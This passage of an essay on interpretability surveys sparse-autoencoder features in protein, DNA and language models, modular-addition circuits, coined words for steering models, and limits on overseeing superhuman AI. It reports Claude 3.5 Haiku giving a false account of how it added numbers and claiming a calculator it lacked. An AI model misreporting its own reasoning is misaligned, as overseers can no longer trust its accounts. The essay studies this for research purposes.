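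These labels are human concepts, though people learned them through laboratory work rather than by looking at sequences. If the peak of Olah's curve depended on how well people do a task unaided, even the smallest protein model would be far past it, and most of its features should be alien.

### How many features match a known label

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest version of ESM-2, a family of protein language models from Meta. The network has six layers of 320 neurons, and each autoencoder turned one layer into 10,240 features. Simon and Zou then took 50,000 proteins and compared the places where each feature was active with 433 kinds of Swiss-Prot label, such as binding sites and structural motifs. They scored each pairing of a feature with a label by

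F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the feature's active positions that lie inside a labelled region, and R is the share of labelled regions in which the feature is active at least once. One feature was active at only two positions in each tyrosine recombinase region, which is hundreds of amino acids long, and nowhere else. P is 1 because every active position was inside a labelled region, and R is 1 because the feature was active in every region, so F1 is also 1. If R counted amino acids instead of regions, it would be 0.011 and the feature would look useless.

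A feature counted as matching a label if its F1 score was above 0.5 on both halves of the protein set. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a label, and features matched up to 143 of the 433 labels. At most 46 neurons in a layer matched, covering 15 labels. When Simon and Zou shuffled the network's weights and repeated the process, no features matched. The network had therefore learned familiar concepts, and much of the difficulty of reading its neurons came from superposition.

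The threshold was lenient. A feature that is active in every labelled region can pass with a precision of 0.34, so about two-thirds of its activity can be outside those regions. Some matched features may therefore represent something broader than the label, or something different that overlaps with it.

A match also doesn't show that the network uses the feature as the label implies. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of models for interpreting genetic variants, gives a similar warning about attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different positions. Up to 63% of the strongest attention links connect amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance, but this does not prove that the predictions depend on structure.

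Simon and Zou tested a few features by intervening on them. In collagen, the amino acid glycine appears at every third position, and three features were active on this pattern. They gave the network a short sequence with one visible glycine and a hidden position three places later. When they increased any of the three features at the visible glycine, the network gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position too. Features for glycine in general affected only the position where the researchers changed them. The network seems to use the three features to continue the pattern, though Simon and Zou chose this example because its outcome was easy to measure.

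A later version of *InterPLM* reports that an ESM-2 model with 650 million weights captures substantially more interpretable concepts than one with 8 million. We would expect the opposite if interpretability declined as models became more capable. But this comparison covers only two models, and the share of the network that people can interpret may still be smaller in the larger one.

### The features that matched nothing

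In every layer, at least 7,692 features matched no Swiss-Prot label, and across all layers fewer than 20% of features matched one. Simon and Zou then took a random sample of 1,200 features, both matched and unmatched, and for each one showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, about 40 proteins with different levels of activation. Claude wrote a description of the feature and used it to predict how active the feature would be on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72, and the descriptions were about as accurate for unmatched features as for matched ones.

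This suggests that many unmatched features can be described. One responds to a type of spiral structure that biologists know but Swiss-Prot does not label. However, Claude also received the database's information about each protein when making its predictions, so a description like "active in a certain family of bacterial enzymes" could score well without identifying the pattern in the sequence.

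Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in the database. Feature 939 is active on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a group of enzymes. Simon and Zou looked at the proteins on which it was most active, and all but one, B2GFH1, had a Nudix label. The amino acids around the active position in B2GFH1 closely resembled those in the labelled proteins, so Simon and Zou checked InterPro, another protein database, which lists a Nudix motif in B2GFH1. The scoring would have counted the feature's activity there as a mistake, even though it was correct.

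Independent reviewers on PREreview, a platform for comments on preprints, asked why the protein had no label. Biologists normally label a new protein by searching for similar sequences with a program such as BLAST, and the reviewers thought this would probably have worked here. The InterPro entry supports their view because it shows that someone had already found the motif without ESM-2, so the example is a useful correction to one database but not a discovery.

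Simon and Zou also describe a feature that is active around the places where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound. Most of these enzymes have no labelled binding sites. The researchers proposed where the sites should be by comparing the unlabelled enzymes with a labelled one, and they note that confirming this would take further work.

### Linking features to measurable properties

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, studied the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2. Their main text gives no overall count of matched and unmatched features. They were concerned that matching features to existing labels would overlook anything new, so they instead trained linear classifiers on the features to predict properties that biologists can measure, such as where in the cell a protein goes, and then examined the features with the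 largest weights.

For proteins that go to the cell nucleus, several of the top features were active on nuclear localisation signals, the short sequences that direct proteins there. Biologists already knew about these signals, but Adams and colleagues argue that the result would otherwise have given them a strong hypothesis to test. For heat resistance, many of the important features simply detected particular amino acids, such as glutamine, which is known to be rarer in heat-resistant proteins.

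Other predictive features remained unexplained. One that helped predict whether a protein sits in a membrane was active mainly on long runs of the amino acid alanine, and the team could not say why. They suggested the cause could be biased training data, limitations of the autoencoder or of ESM-2, or an undiscovered biological mechanism. They also found it hard to interpret many of the features used to predict whether hamster cells, which drug makers use to produce proteins, would successfully make a given human protein.

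Anyone can describe what activates the alanine feature, but that description doesn't explain why the pattern holds in the world. That question is more for biologists than for interpretability researchers.

### A virus feature in Evo 2

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) presents a model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA from across the living world. Its developers trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on one layer and looked for features that were more active in stretches of DNA with a known label. They found features for genes, for boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, and for structures in the proteins that DNA encodes. They describe some of these features but don't report how many features matched a label or how many failed to.

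The Evo 2 developers' most striking example is feature 19746, which is active on prophages, stretches of DNA that viruses have inserted into bacterial genomes. It is also active on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store in their CRISPR arrays as a record of past infections. The feature stayed active when the developers scrambled those pieces, so its activity did not depend only on memorised viral sequences. The developers concluded that the model associates the stored pieces with viruses. The feature may instead respond to the distinctive repeats around the pieces, regardless of the sequence between them.

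In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) independently tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. It picked out the prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the feature scored 0.636. A classifier they trained directly on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional program scored about 0.79. So "prophage feature" is a reasonable but inexact name for feature 19746.

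In the same study, researchers examined by hand 305 regions that at least two DNA models had flagged as viral but that had no label in the reference data. They judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones. The other 191 had weak evidence, looked like other kinds of mobile DNA or were unlikely to be viral. One of the likely prophages, about 44,000 letters long, contained 18 genes for packaging viral DNA and building the virus's head and tail. The reference data was therefore incomplete, but most of the unlabelled regions were not clear discoveries.

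### Discovering concepts and detecting them

Feature 19746 did worse than a classifier trained for the purpose, and researchers have repeatedly seen similar results in language models. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers using sparse autoencoder features did no better than classifiers using the model's activations directly. Results like this led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

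Peng and colleagues argue that these tests were unfair to the method because the researcher chose the concept in advance. Anyone who already has labels can do better by using the activations directly, since the autoencoder's copy loses some information. The autoencoder is more useful for providing a list of candidate concepts, from which the researcher can pick the ones that predict an outcome. In one study, this procedure found more statistically significant predictors of which headlines people click on than several alternatives did, including asking a language model for ideas.

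A feature's errors also do less harm in discovery, because once the feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and test it without the feature. Even if the feature missed half the relevant headlines, they can still find out whether the concept matters.

The distinction is less clear for proteins. Adams and colleagues found that classifiers using autoencoder features performed about as well as those using ESM-2's activations, and consistently better in most layers at predicting local structures such as helices. Even if an autoencoder loses some information, a simple classifier need not do worse if what remains is easier to use. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders may still turn out to be useful for known concepts. They also note the objection that the most important problems, such as steering a model's behaviour, may be ones where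 the concept is already known.

How well Peng and colleagues' argument applies to superhuman tasks depends largely on what "unknown" means. They call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it in advance as the answer to the research question. For example, a researcher knows what surprise is but may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks. The argument therefore covers familiar concepts in unexpected roles, but it is weaker for machine concepts, because the direct check requires someone to state the concept clearly enough to label data for it.

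### An Alzheimer's marker from DNA fragments

In 2026 Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported a discovery of this kind. Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. These fragments carry chemical tags, called methylation, that affect which genes are active. Earlier research had linked changes in these tags to Alzheimer's disease. Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights, on human DNA with and without the tags. The company added a classifier that used Pleiades' activations to detect Alzheimer's from blood samples.

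Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that probes could read both methylation and fragment length from the combined system's activations, but this did not show which of them the classifier relied on. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. Researchers already used fragment length in cancer detection but had not systematically applied it to Alzheimer's.

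The team next tested fragment length without Pleiades. They calculated seven statistics, such as the average length and the share of very short fragments, for each of 354 regions of the genome. They kept the 11 of these 2,478 candidates that were useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training data. That data came from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. They combined the 11 statistics in a simple formula and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. For comparison, they did the same with methylation and with estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

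| Measurements used | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing, but the test was too small to show that it also did better than methylation or cell types, whose intervals overlap heavily with its own. Another group's preprint, *Circulating Cell-Free DNA Methylation Profiles Enable Disease-Specific Detection*, used methylation in a study of 219 blood samples, so methylation may be more informative than it looks here.

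Even if fragment length predicts the diagnosis, the disease may not cause the change in length. *Longitudinal cell-free DNA methylome and fragmentome profiles in health*, a study of 432 samples from healthy people, found signatures of demographic origin in the profiles. Fragment patterns may also reflect poor health in general. According to ecancer's *AI-based liquid biopsy may detect liver fibrosis, cirrhosis and chronic disease signals* (2026), researchers at Johns Hopkins used them to detect liver disease and think they may indicate a broader burden of chronic illness. Goodfire's team matched patients and controls for age and sex in the training data, which helps but would not remove differences in other illnesses or in how clinics handled the samples.

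The team also tried a final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51, about the same as guessing. Goodfire infers that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. The result does count against the signal being a general marker of brain disease. But a classifier that had learned some peculiarity of the Alzheimer's samples would probably fail on the Parkinson's samples too.

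Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. But the research report calls it an early proof of concept and says the analysis cannot distinguish disease biology from artefacts of data collection. The report's description fits the evidence better. Outside coverage has added little. The trade publication GEN repeats the claim of a new class of markers and mentions that Prima Mente is running longer-term studies. There appears to be no independent replication so far, though Goodfire says tests on larger groups are under way.

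Whatever those tests find, DNA fragment length is a simple concept, and any biologist can measure it. The autoencoder helped by singling it out from a huge number of possible signals.

### What an unlabelled feature might be

A feature without a label may represent something biologists know well but have not entered in the database. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main catalogue of short functional patterns in the proteins of complex organisms had only about 350 entries in 2025, because finding each one takes slow laboratory work. The first step is to search other databases and look for similar sequences, as PREreview's reviewers recommended.

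If that finds nothing, the feature could still be a product of the autoencoder. Adams and colleagues found that allowing fewer features to be active at once, or making the list of features longer, produced more features specific to one family of proteins, so some of what researchers find depends on their settings. A feature is more credible if it reappears when they retrain the autoencoder with different settings and data. It is more credible still if changing it alters the network's predictions consistently, as with glycine in collagen. *Genome-Factory* (2025), which presents a software library for genome models, describes its autoencoder tool as an initial step and not a validated means of biological discovery.

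A feature that passes these tests is part of how the network works, but it may reflect a quirk of the data. In an early layer of ESM-2, the feature that best predicted helices only detected proline, an amino acid that often occurs where helices end. Another feature predicted loose, unfolded regions by detecting the start of the chain, where such regions are common. These correlations are real, but it would be a mistake to treat them as causes.

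Researchers can expose such shortcuts by testing a model on data where the correlation should not hold. Lindsey and colleagues shuffled the letters within each DNA sequence, which preserves its composition but destroys its meaning. The models' scores for telling viral from bacterial DNA fell to between 0 and 0.13, so composition explained little of their success. Evo 2's developers applied its gene-structure features to the genome of the woolly mammoth, which was not in the training data. The features still worked, though this is a fairly easy test if the model had seen the genomes of the mammoth's living relatives. An equivalent test for the Alzheimer's marker would use a much larger group of patients from different hospitals, with samples from patients and controls handled the same way.

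Shared ancestry also makes features harder to interpret. Related proteins have many letters in common because they descend from the same ancestor, and not all of those letters affect what the protein does. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein models mostly learn patterns that evolution has preserved rather than the physics of folding. A feature can therefore accurately reflect a protein family's history without showing how its proteins fold or work.

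*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examined a model that predicts the melting temperature of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Features associated with high melting temperatures were active on known stabilising structures and also on amino acids that nobody had previously linked to stability. The study calls these amino acids candidates, and only an experiment can settle whether they affect stability. A laboratory could replace them one at a time and measure whether the nanobody melts at a lower temperature.

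This would work even if nobody could put the feature into words, because the experimenter only needs to know which letters to change. But each experiment takes time, and even the smallest ESM-2 model has thousands of unmatched features in every layer. Choosing which features to test takes judgement, and the nanobody study relied on experts to interpret its features by hand. Features are also only part of an explanation. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026) notes that the pathways by which protein models turn features into predictions remain poorly understood.

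## Language models: predicting text and doing arithmetic

Protein and genome models predict sequences that nobody can read. A language model first trains on a similar task with text, predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Even small models do this much better than people, although people read text easily.

### People and models at the same guessing game

In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the most likely next token in passages from a large collection of web pages. After each guess, participants saw the correct token before guessing the next one. Their average accuracy over 18,530 guesses was 29%. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, scored 56% on the same collection. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many weights as GPT-3, beat every participant. Practice made little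 difference. The seven people who each guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

Part of the gap may exist because people are not used to seeing text cut into tokens. The gap shrank considerably when the team counted only whole-word tokens. But this also removed many rare names, which models know much more about than people do, so it is unclear whether the unfamiliar format or the names mattered more.

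Language models give every possible next token a probability instead of making a single best guess, and training raises the probability of the correct one. The usual measure of how well they predict is perplexity, 2^L, where L is the average of −log₂ p and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A predictor that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options.

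Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. In another experiment, the researchers therefore showed 54 people the correct token y alongside an alternative x from a small model, GPT-2 small, and asked how likely each was compared with the other. If h(x) is a person's probability for x, each answer gives a ratio h(x)/h(y). All the probabilities add up to 1, so

h(y) = 1 / Σ (h(x)/h(y))

where the sum runs over every token x. The team estimated the sum from a sample. By this measure too, people did worse than GPT-2 small. The estimate is rough, and Shlegeris and colleagues think part of the result reflects how bad people are at stating probabilities.

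People at the time still wrote more coherent text than these models. A writer needs only one good continuation and doesn't have to weigh all the plausible ones, as a predictor does. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models' lead in prediction may reflect how much general knowledge they store, and that a model could predict text well and still plan badly.

*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) describes a decline like the one in image classifiers. Readers' expectations about the next word affect how they read, so researchers have used language models to explain reading behaviour. In recent years, models have become better at predicting words but worse at explaining how people read. Oh and Linzen attribute this to the amount of text the models train on and to their better memory of both that text and the current passage.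 If they are right, the models became less like human readers by remembering more, which doesn't require concepts unfamiliar to people.

### Whether readable features count against the curve

Shlegeris and colleagues connect their result to Olah's curve. Even the small language models of 2022 were well past its peak when judged on predicting text, the task they train on, as protein models are on theirs. Yet researchers have found many easy-to-name features in language models. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a pregnant patient's symptoms and asked what else a doctor should check. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the word did not appear in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested a question about a different illness.

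This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that a system's concepts become alien as soon as it outperforms people at its training task. It is weaker evidence about Go or protein folding, because people write text mostly about things they have words for. A model can hardly predict a medical article without representing the illnesses in it. Its advantage could come from knowing more names, phrases and facts than any reader does.

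The result also depends on which task is used to compare models with people. In 2022, most people considered language models worse than humans at answering questions and writing code, so a defender of the curve could say the models were still on the rising part. Unless researchers specify the task in advance, readable features in a language model can fit either side of the peak.

Only some of the model's features are readable, and its lead over people could depend mostly on the others. The usual way of counting the readable ones has also proved unreliable.

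### Random networks with readable features

An autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features. That is too many for people to describe, so researchers usually have a language model write and test the descriptions, as Simon and Zou did for protein features.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether automated interpretability scores differ between trained and untrained networks. The team trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description and used it to judge whether the highlighted words in a passage activated the feature. Trained and random networks often had similar scores in the larger models, but their scores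 differed more in the smaller ones. When the team fed a trained model random noise instead of words, its scores fell to about chance, so the test does detect some structure.

A random network can have describable features because it still carries information about its input. If the word "river" always produces similar activations, an autoencoder can give it a feature, and "active on the word river" is an accurate description. The team checked for this by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens, using entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is a token's share of the activity. In base 2, a feature that responds to one token scores 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens scores 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks, where one would expect more abstract features. In random networks it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

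A high average score therefore doesn't establish that a network learned the features during training. Simon and Zou's matches with database labels are stronger evidence of learning, because they disappeared when the researchers shuffled the network's weights. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work in which autoencoders found considerably more structure in trained chess networks than in random ones, so the problem may be worse for language than for games.

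*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. This is a serious limitation if the features that matter most are rare, as with KataGo's loops.

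In tests on real language models, mainly Google's Gemma 2, the researchers compared normal autoencoders with ones whose feature directions had to stay near their random starting points. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for the accuracy of automated descriptions, against 0.90 for the normal ones. The restricted ones also did about as well at changing one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as which language people speak there.

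The comparison is less damaging to autoencoders than it sounds, because the restricted ones could still learn a lot. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which left room for a learned component of up to 0.6 perpendicular to it (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Autoencoders with completely fixed random directions did much worse. In one comparison, they reproduced 58% of the variation in activations, while normal ones reproduced 85%. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests rather than of autoencoders in general, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls autoencoders a valuable tool.

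### Addition by rotation

Arithmetic allows a stricter check, because researchers can compare a proposed explanation with the network's output for every possible question. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Nanda considers this kind of model easier to interpret than large ones. Modular addition wraps around like a 12-hour clock, on which 10 + 3 = 1. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, so 60 + 70 = 17.

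The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised these and did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too. This delayed jump is called grokking. By studying the weights and activations, the researchers worked out the method it had learned:

1. Place each number on a circle. The network represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are.
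2. Add the two angles, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Score every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. Repeat this on five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and add up the scores.

The numbers are simpler on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30° when k = 1. The number 10 is at 300°, with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.87, and 3 is at 90°, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. For 10 + 3, the identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The answer 1 therefore scores 1, the answer 2 scores 0.87, and the answer 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

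With only one circle for 113 numbers, the correct answer would score barely higher than some wrong answers. With k = 1, an answer that was off by one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. If all five of the network's circles counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary, rather than calculate sines and cosines on five circles. But each step of the second method uses only school trigonometry, so anyone who knows the identities can follow all of it.

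The evidence that the network works this way is unusually strong. Most of its 512 neurons depended mainly on a single circle. When Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of them with simple formulas, the network's error rose by only 3% and its accuracy did not change. Removing everything from the output except the terms for the five circles reduced the error by 70%, while removing any one of the circles greatly increased it. This explanation comes closer to Christiano's replacement standard than the other explanations of networks described so far.

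Modular addition is easy for people, so we can't learn much about superhuman skill from the study. It does show that people can fully understand a method they would never have chosen. But the analysis took a lot of manual work, even for a one-layer model trained on one simple task.

### Networks that add in other ways

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different method. They call the method above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network also places numbers on circles, but it takes the midpoint between two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line between 2 o'clock and 8 o'clock. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint falls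 on.

Using the midpoint fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums are 8 and 10. The network makes up for this with several circles that put the numbers in different orders. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave the correct answer for 33% of pairs, and three circles together gave it for 91%.

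The Pizza's score for an answer is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. When the team isolated individual circles in a Pizza network, this formula explained 99% of the variation in its outputs, and the Clock formula explained 75%. Someone who had tested only the Clock formula might have thought it explained the network fairly well, although it described a method the network wasn't using.

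Small changes in design could switch a network from one method to the other. Networks that relied heavily on attention tended to learn the Clock, while those that relied more on their other layers tended to learn the Pizza. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in clean circles, and about 6–12% of deeper ones did. The test for a clean circle was strict, but Zhong and colleagues left the other networks largely unexplained. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that one abstract algorithm underlies the different solutions. If so, the variety may be less of an obstacle than it appears.

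Modular multiplication was harder to explain. Networks that learned it seemed to use every possible frequency instead of a handful, and researchers concluded that the networks' method was fundamentally different and less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the confusion arose because researchers had used a mathematical tool suited to addition. A version of the tool suited to multiplication reveals a simple pattern in which the network turns multiplication into addition, much as logarithms do.

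For example, the powers of 3 modulo 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. 6 is the third power and 5 is the fifth, so multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 8. The powers repeat after six, so the eighth power is the same as the second, which is 2. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 30 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The method had looked alien because researchers were measuring the wrong quantities, and someone studying a superhuman network could make the same mistake.

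Models trained on ordinary text seem to use related methods. According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), three language models represent numbers as points on a helix, a spiral that moves forward as it turns, and add them using a version of the Clock.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, and how it explains itself

Anthropic's 2025 study also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Two groups of features work in parallel. The first estimates the size of the answer, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. The second finds the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activating one for a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95.

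The second group resembles the table of single-digit sums that children memorise, but schools do not teach them to combine it with a rough estimate of the total. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active on text that does not look like arithmetic. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year of publication. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

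The researchers then asked Claude for the sum in one word, followed by a brief explanation of how it got the answer. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But its answer came from the same features as before, which made a rough estimate of the sum and calculated the last digit in parallel. Claude was right that 6 and 9 mattered but wrong about the carrying. The researchers point out that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic through a different process.

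Anyone who can add would have found Claude's explanation convincing, because it describes a correct method that people use. This problem could be worse on a superhuman task. A model that explains itself by imitating people would presumably give the reasons people usually give, which would not mention a concept that people lack. A computer can check a mathematical proof however the model explains its reasoning, but few other tasks allow this.

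One sum is not much evidence about self-explanation in general. The study also includes cases where Claude wrote out its working before answering. In one, Claude was computing a square root, and its written working matched the traced computation. In another, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have.

According to a summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which relays Anthropic's research feed, a July 2026 paper found that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on, control and use in reasoning, while much more processing happens automatically. If the steps of addition are part of that automatic processing, asking Claude about them would not reveal them. Its reports on the smaller set could still be useful if researchers can tell which kind of processing a question concerns.

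### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that ordinary language is part of what makes AI hard to understand. They expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines become superhuman, and propose coining new words for concepts of both kinds. A new word would also discourage people from assuming that a feature resembling "sentiment", for example, matches the human concept exactly.

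One objection is that existing words are enough, since people can describe a new idea at greater length. Hewitt and colleagues reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine, whereas a short word like "house" can form part of "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but not that machine concepts are beyond description. The grandmasters also learned from AlphaZero's positions without new vocabulary.

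To teach a language model a new word, the team adds it to the model's vocabulary and trains its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Training adjusts the embedding until prompts containing the word produce the desired kind of answer. All other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves as before when the word is absent.

In one early experiment, researchers taught Google's model Gemma a new word for varied answers, then repeatedly asked it to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of finding a particular number within ten attempts. Without the new word, Gemma strongly preferred 5 and 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 attempts. Adding the word made its guesses much more varied.

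The researchers trained another new word to capture Gemma's own idea of a good answer, using pairs of answers that Gemma had rated high and low. When requests used the word to ask for something "extremely good", Gemma rated the answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good". Gemma refused to provide a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good", and many of the answers it had rated lowest were refusals. The researchers learned something about Gemma's standards from this, but existing words were enough to describe it.

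In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) then asked a newer Gemma model what its new words meant. The model had seen only examples of the answers each word should produce, not definitions. To test the model's descriptions, the researchers replaced each new word in the prompts with its description and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. In the table, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% matches the training examples. Another model wrote the long descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to 12 questions.

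| What the new word should produce | New word | Long description | Best single-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

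Unlike asking Claude how it added, this test provides a check on self-explanation. But a description can produce the right behaviour without meaning the same thing as the word. For example, the description for wrong answers told the model to reply with random words or characters. This made its answers even worse than the training examples, so the score is above 100%.

Some synonyms made little sense to people, and Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. In an informal experiment, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. This use of "lack" is unfamiliar, but the concept behind it is brevity.

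Later work has also used new words to control models. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) compares this method with fine-tuning, which changes a model's existing weights. It also cites a finding that replacing one word with a newly coined near-synonym can nearly halve the quality of machine translation, so models may need training to understand people's new words too.

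Hewitt and colleagues came closest to a machine concept with a new word for answers that a Gemini model would give a higher probability than a reference answer. People have no simple rule for recognising such answers. When the prompt used the new word, 67% of the trained model's answers were of this kind, compared with 28% when the prompt gave five examples instead. The model learned to use the word, but the experiment did not test whether people could learn its meaning from examples, as the grandmasters tried to do with AlphaZero's concepts.

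## What this means for overseeing such systems

A supervisor has to accept or reject everything a superhuman system does, including the parts nobody can explain, whereas someone who wants to learn from the system can ignore the parts they can't learn.

People have less need to look inside a system when they can judge its outputs. For example, anyone can see whether an image classifier has labelled a dog correctly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) gives the contrasting example of a person trying to decide how good a move by AlphaGo is. That person would like to know the program's reasons, and interpretability might supply them. But the reasons may depend on patterns the person has never learned, so interpretability may be weakest on the tasks where overseers most want it.

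Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind plan for AI that outperforms people because they see no reason for AI to stop improving at human level. The best chess engine in 2024 was rated 3,643, against a human record of 2,882, which implies an expected score of 98.8% for the engine. They credit AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, with an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any person's. They suggest that other systems could also have good representations of subjects people do not grasp naturally. They conclude that people will not be able to oversee such systems alone and will need AI to help.

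AlphaFold's accuracy is good evidence that its skill is superhuman but weaker evidence that it uses concepts unfamiliar to people. Protein language models also outperform people at reading sequences, yet biologists can name many of their features. AlphaFold is relatively easy to supervise because a laboratory can measure a protein's shape and compare it with the prediction. Supervision is harder when no such measurement exists or when it comes too late.

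### Two controllers with the same energy bill

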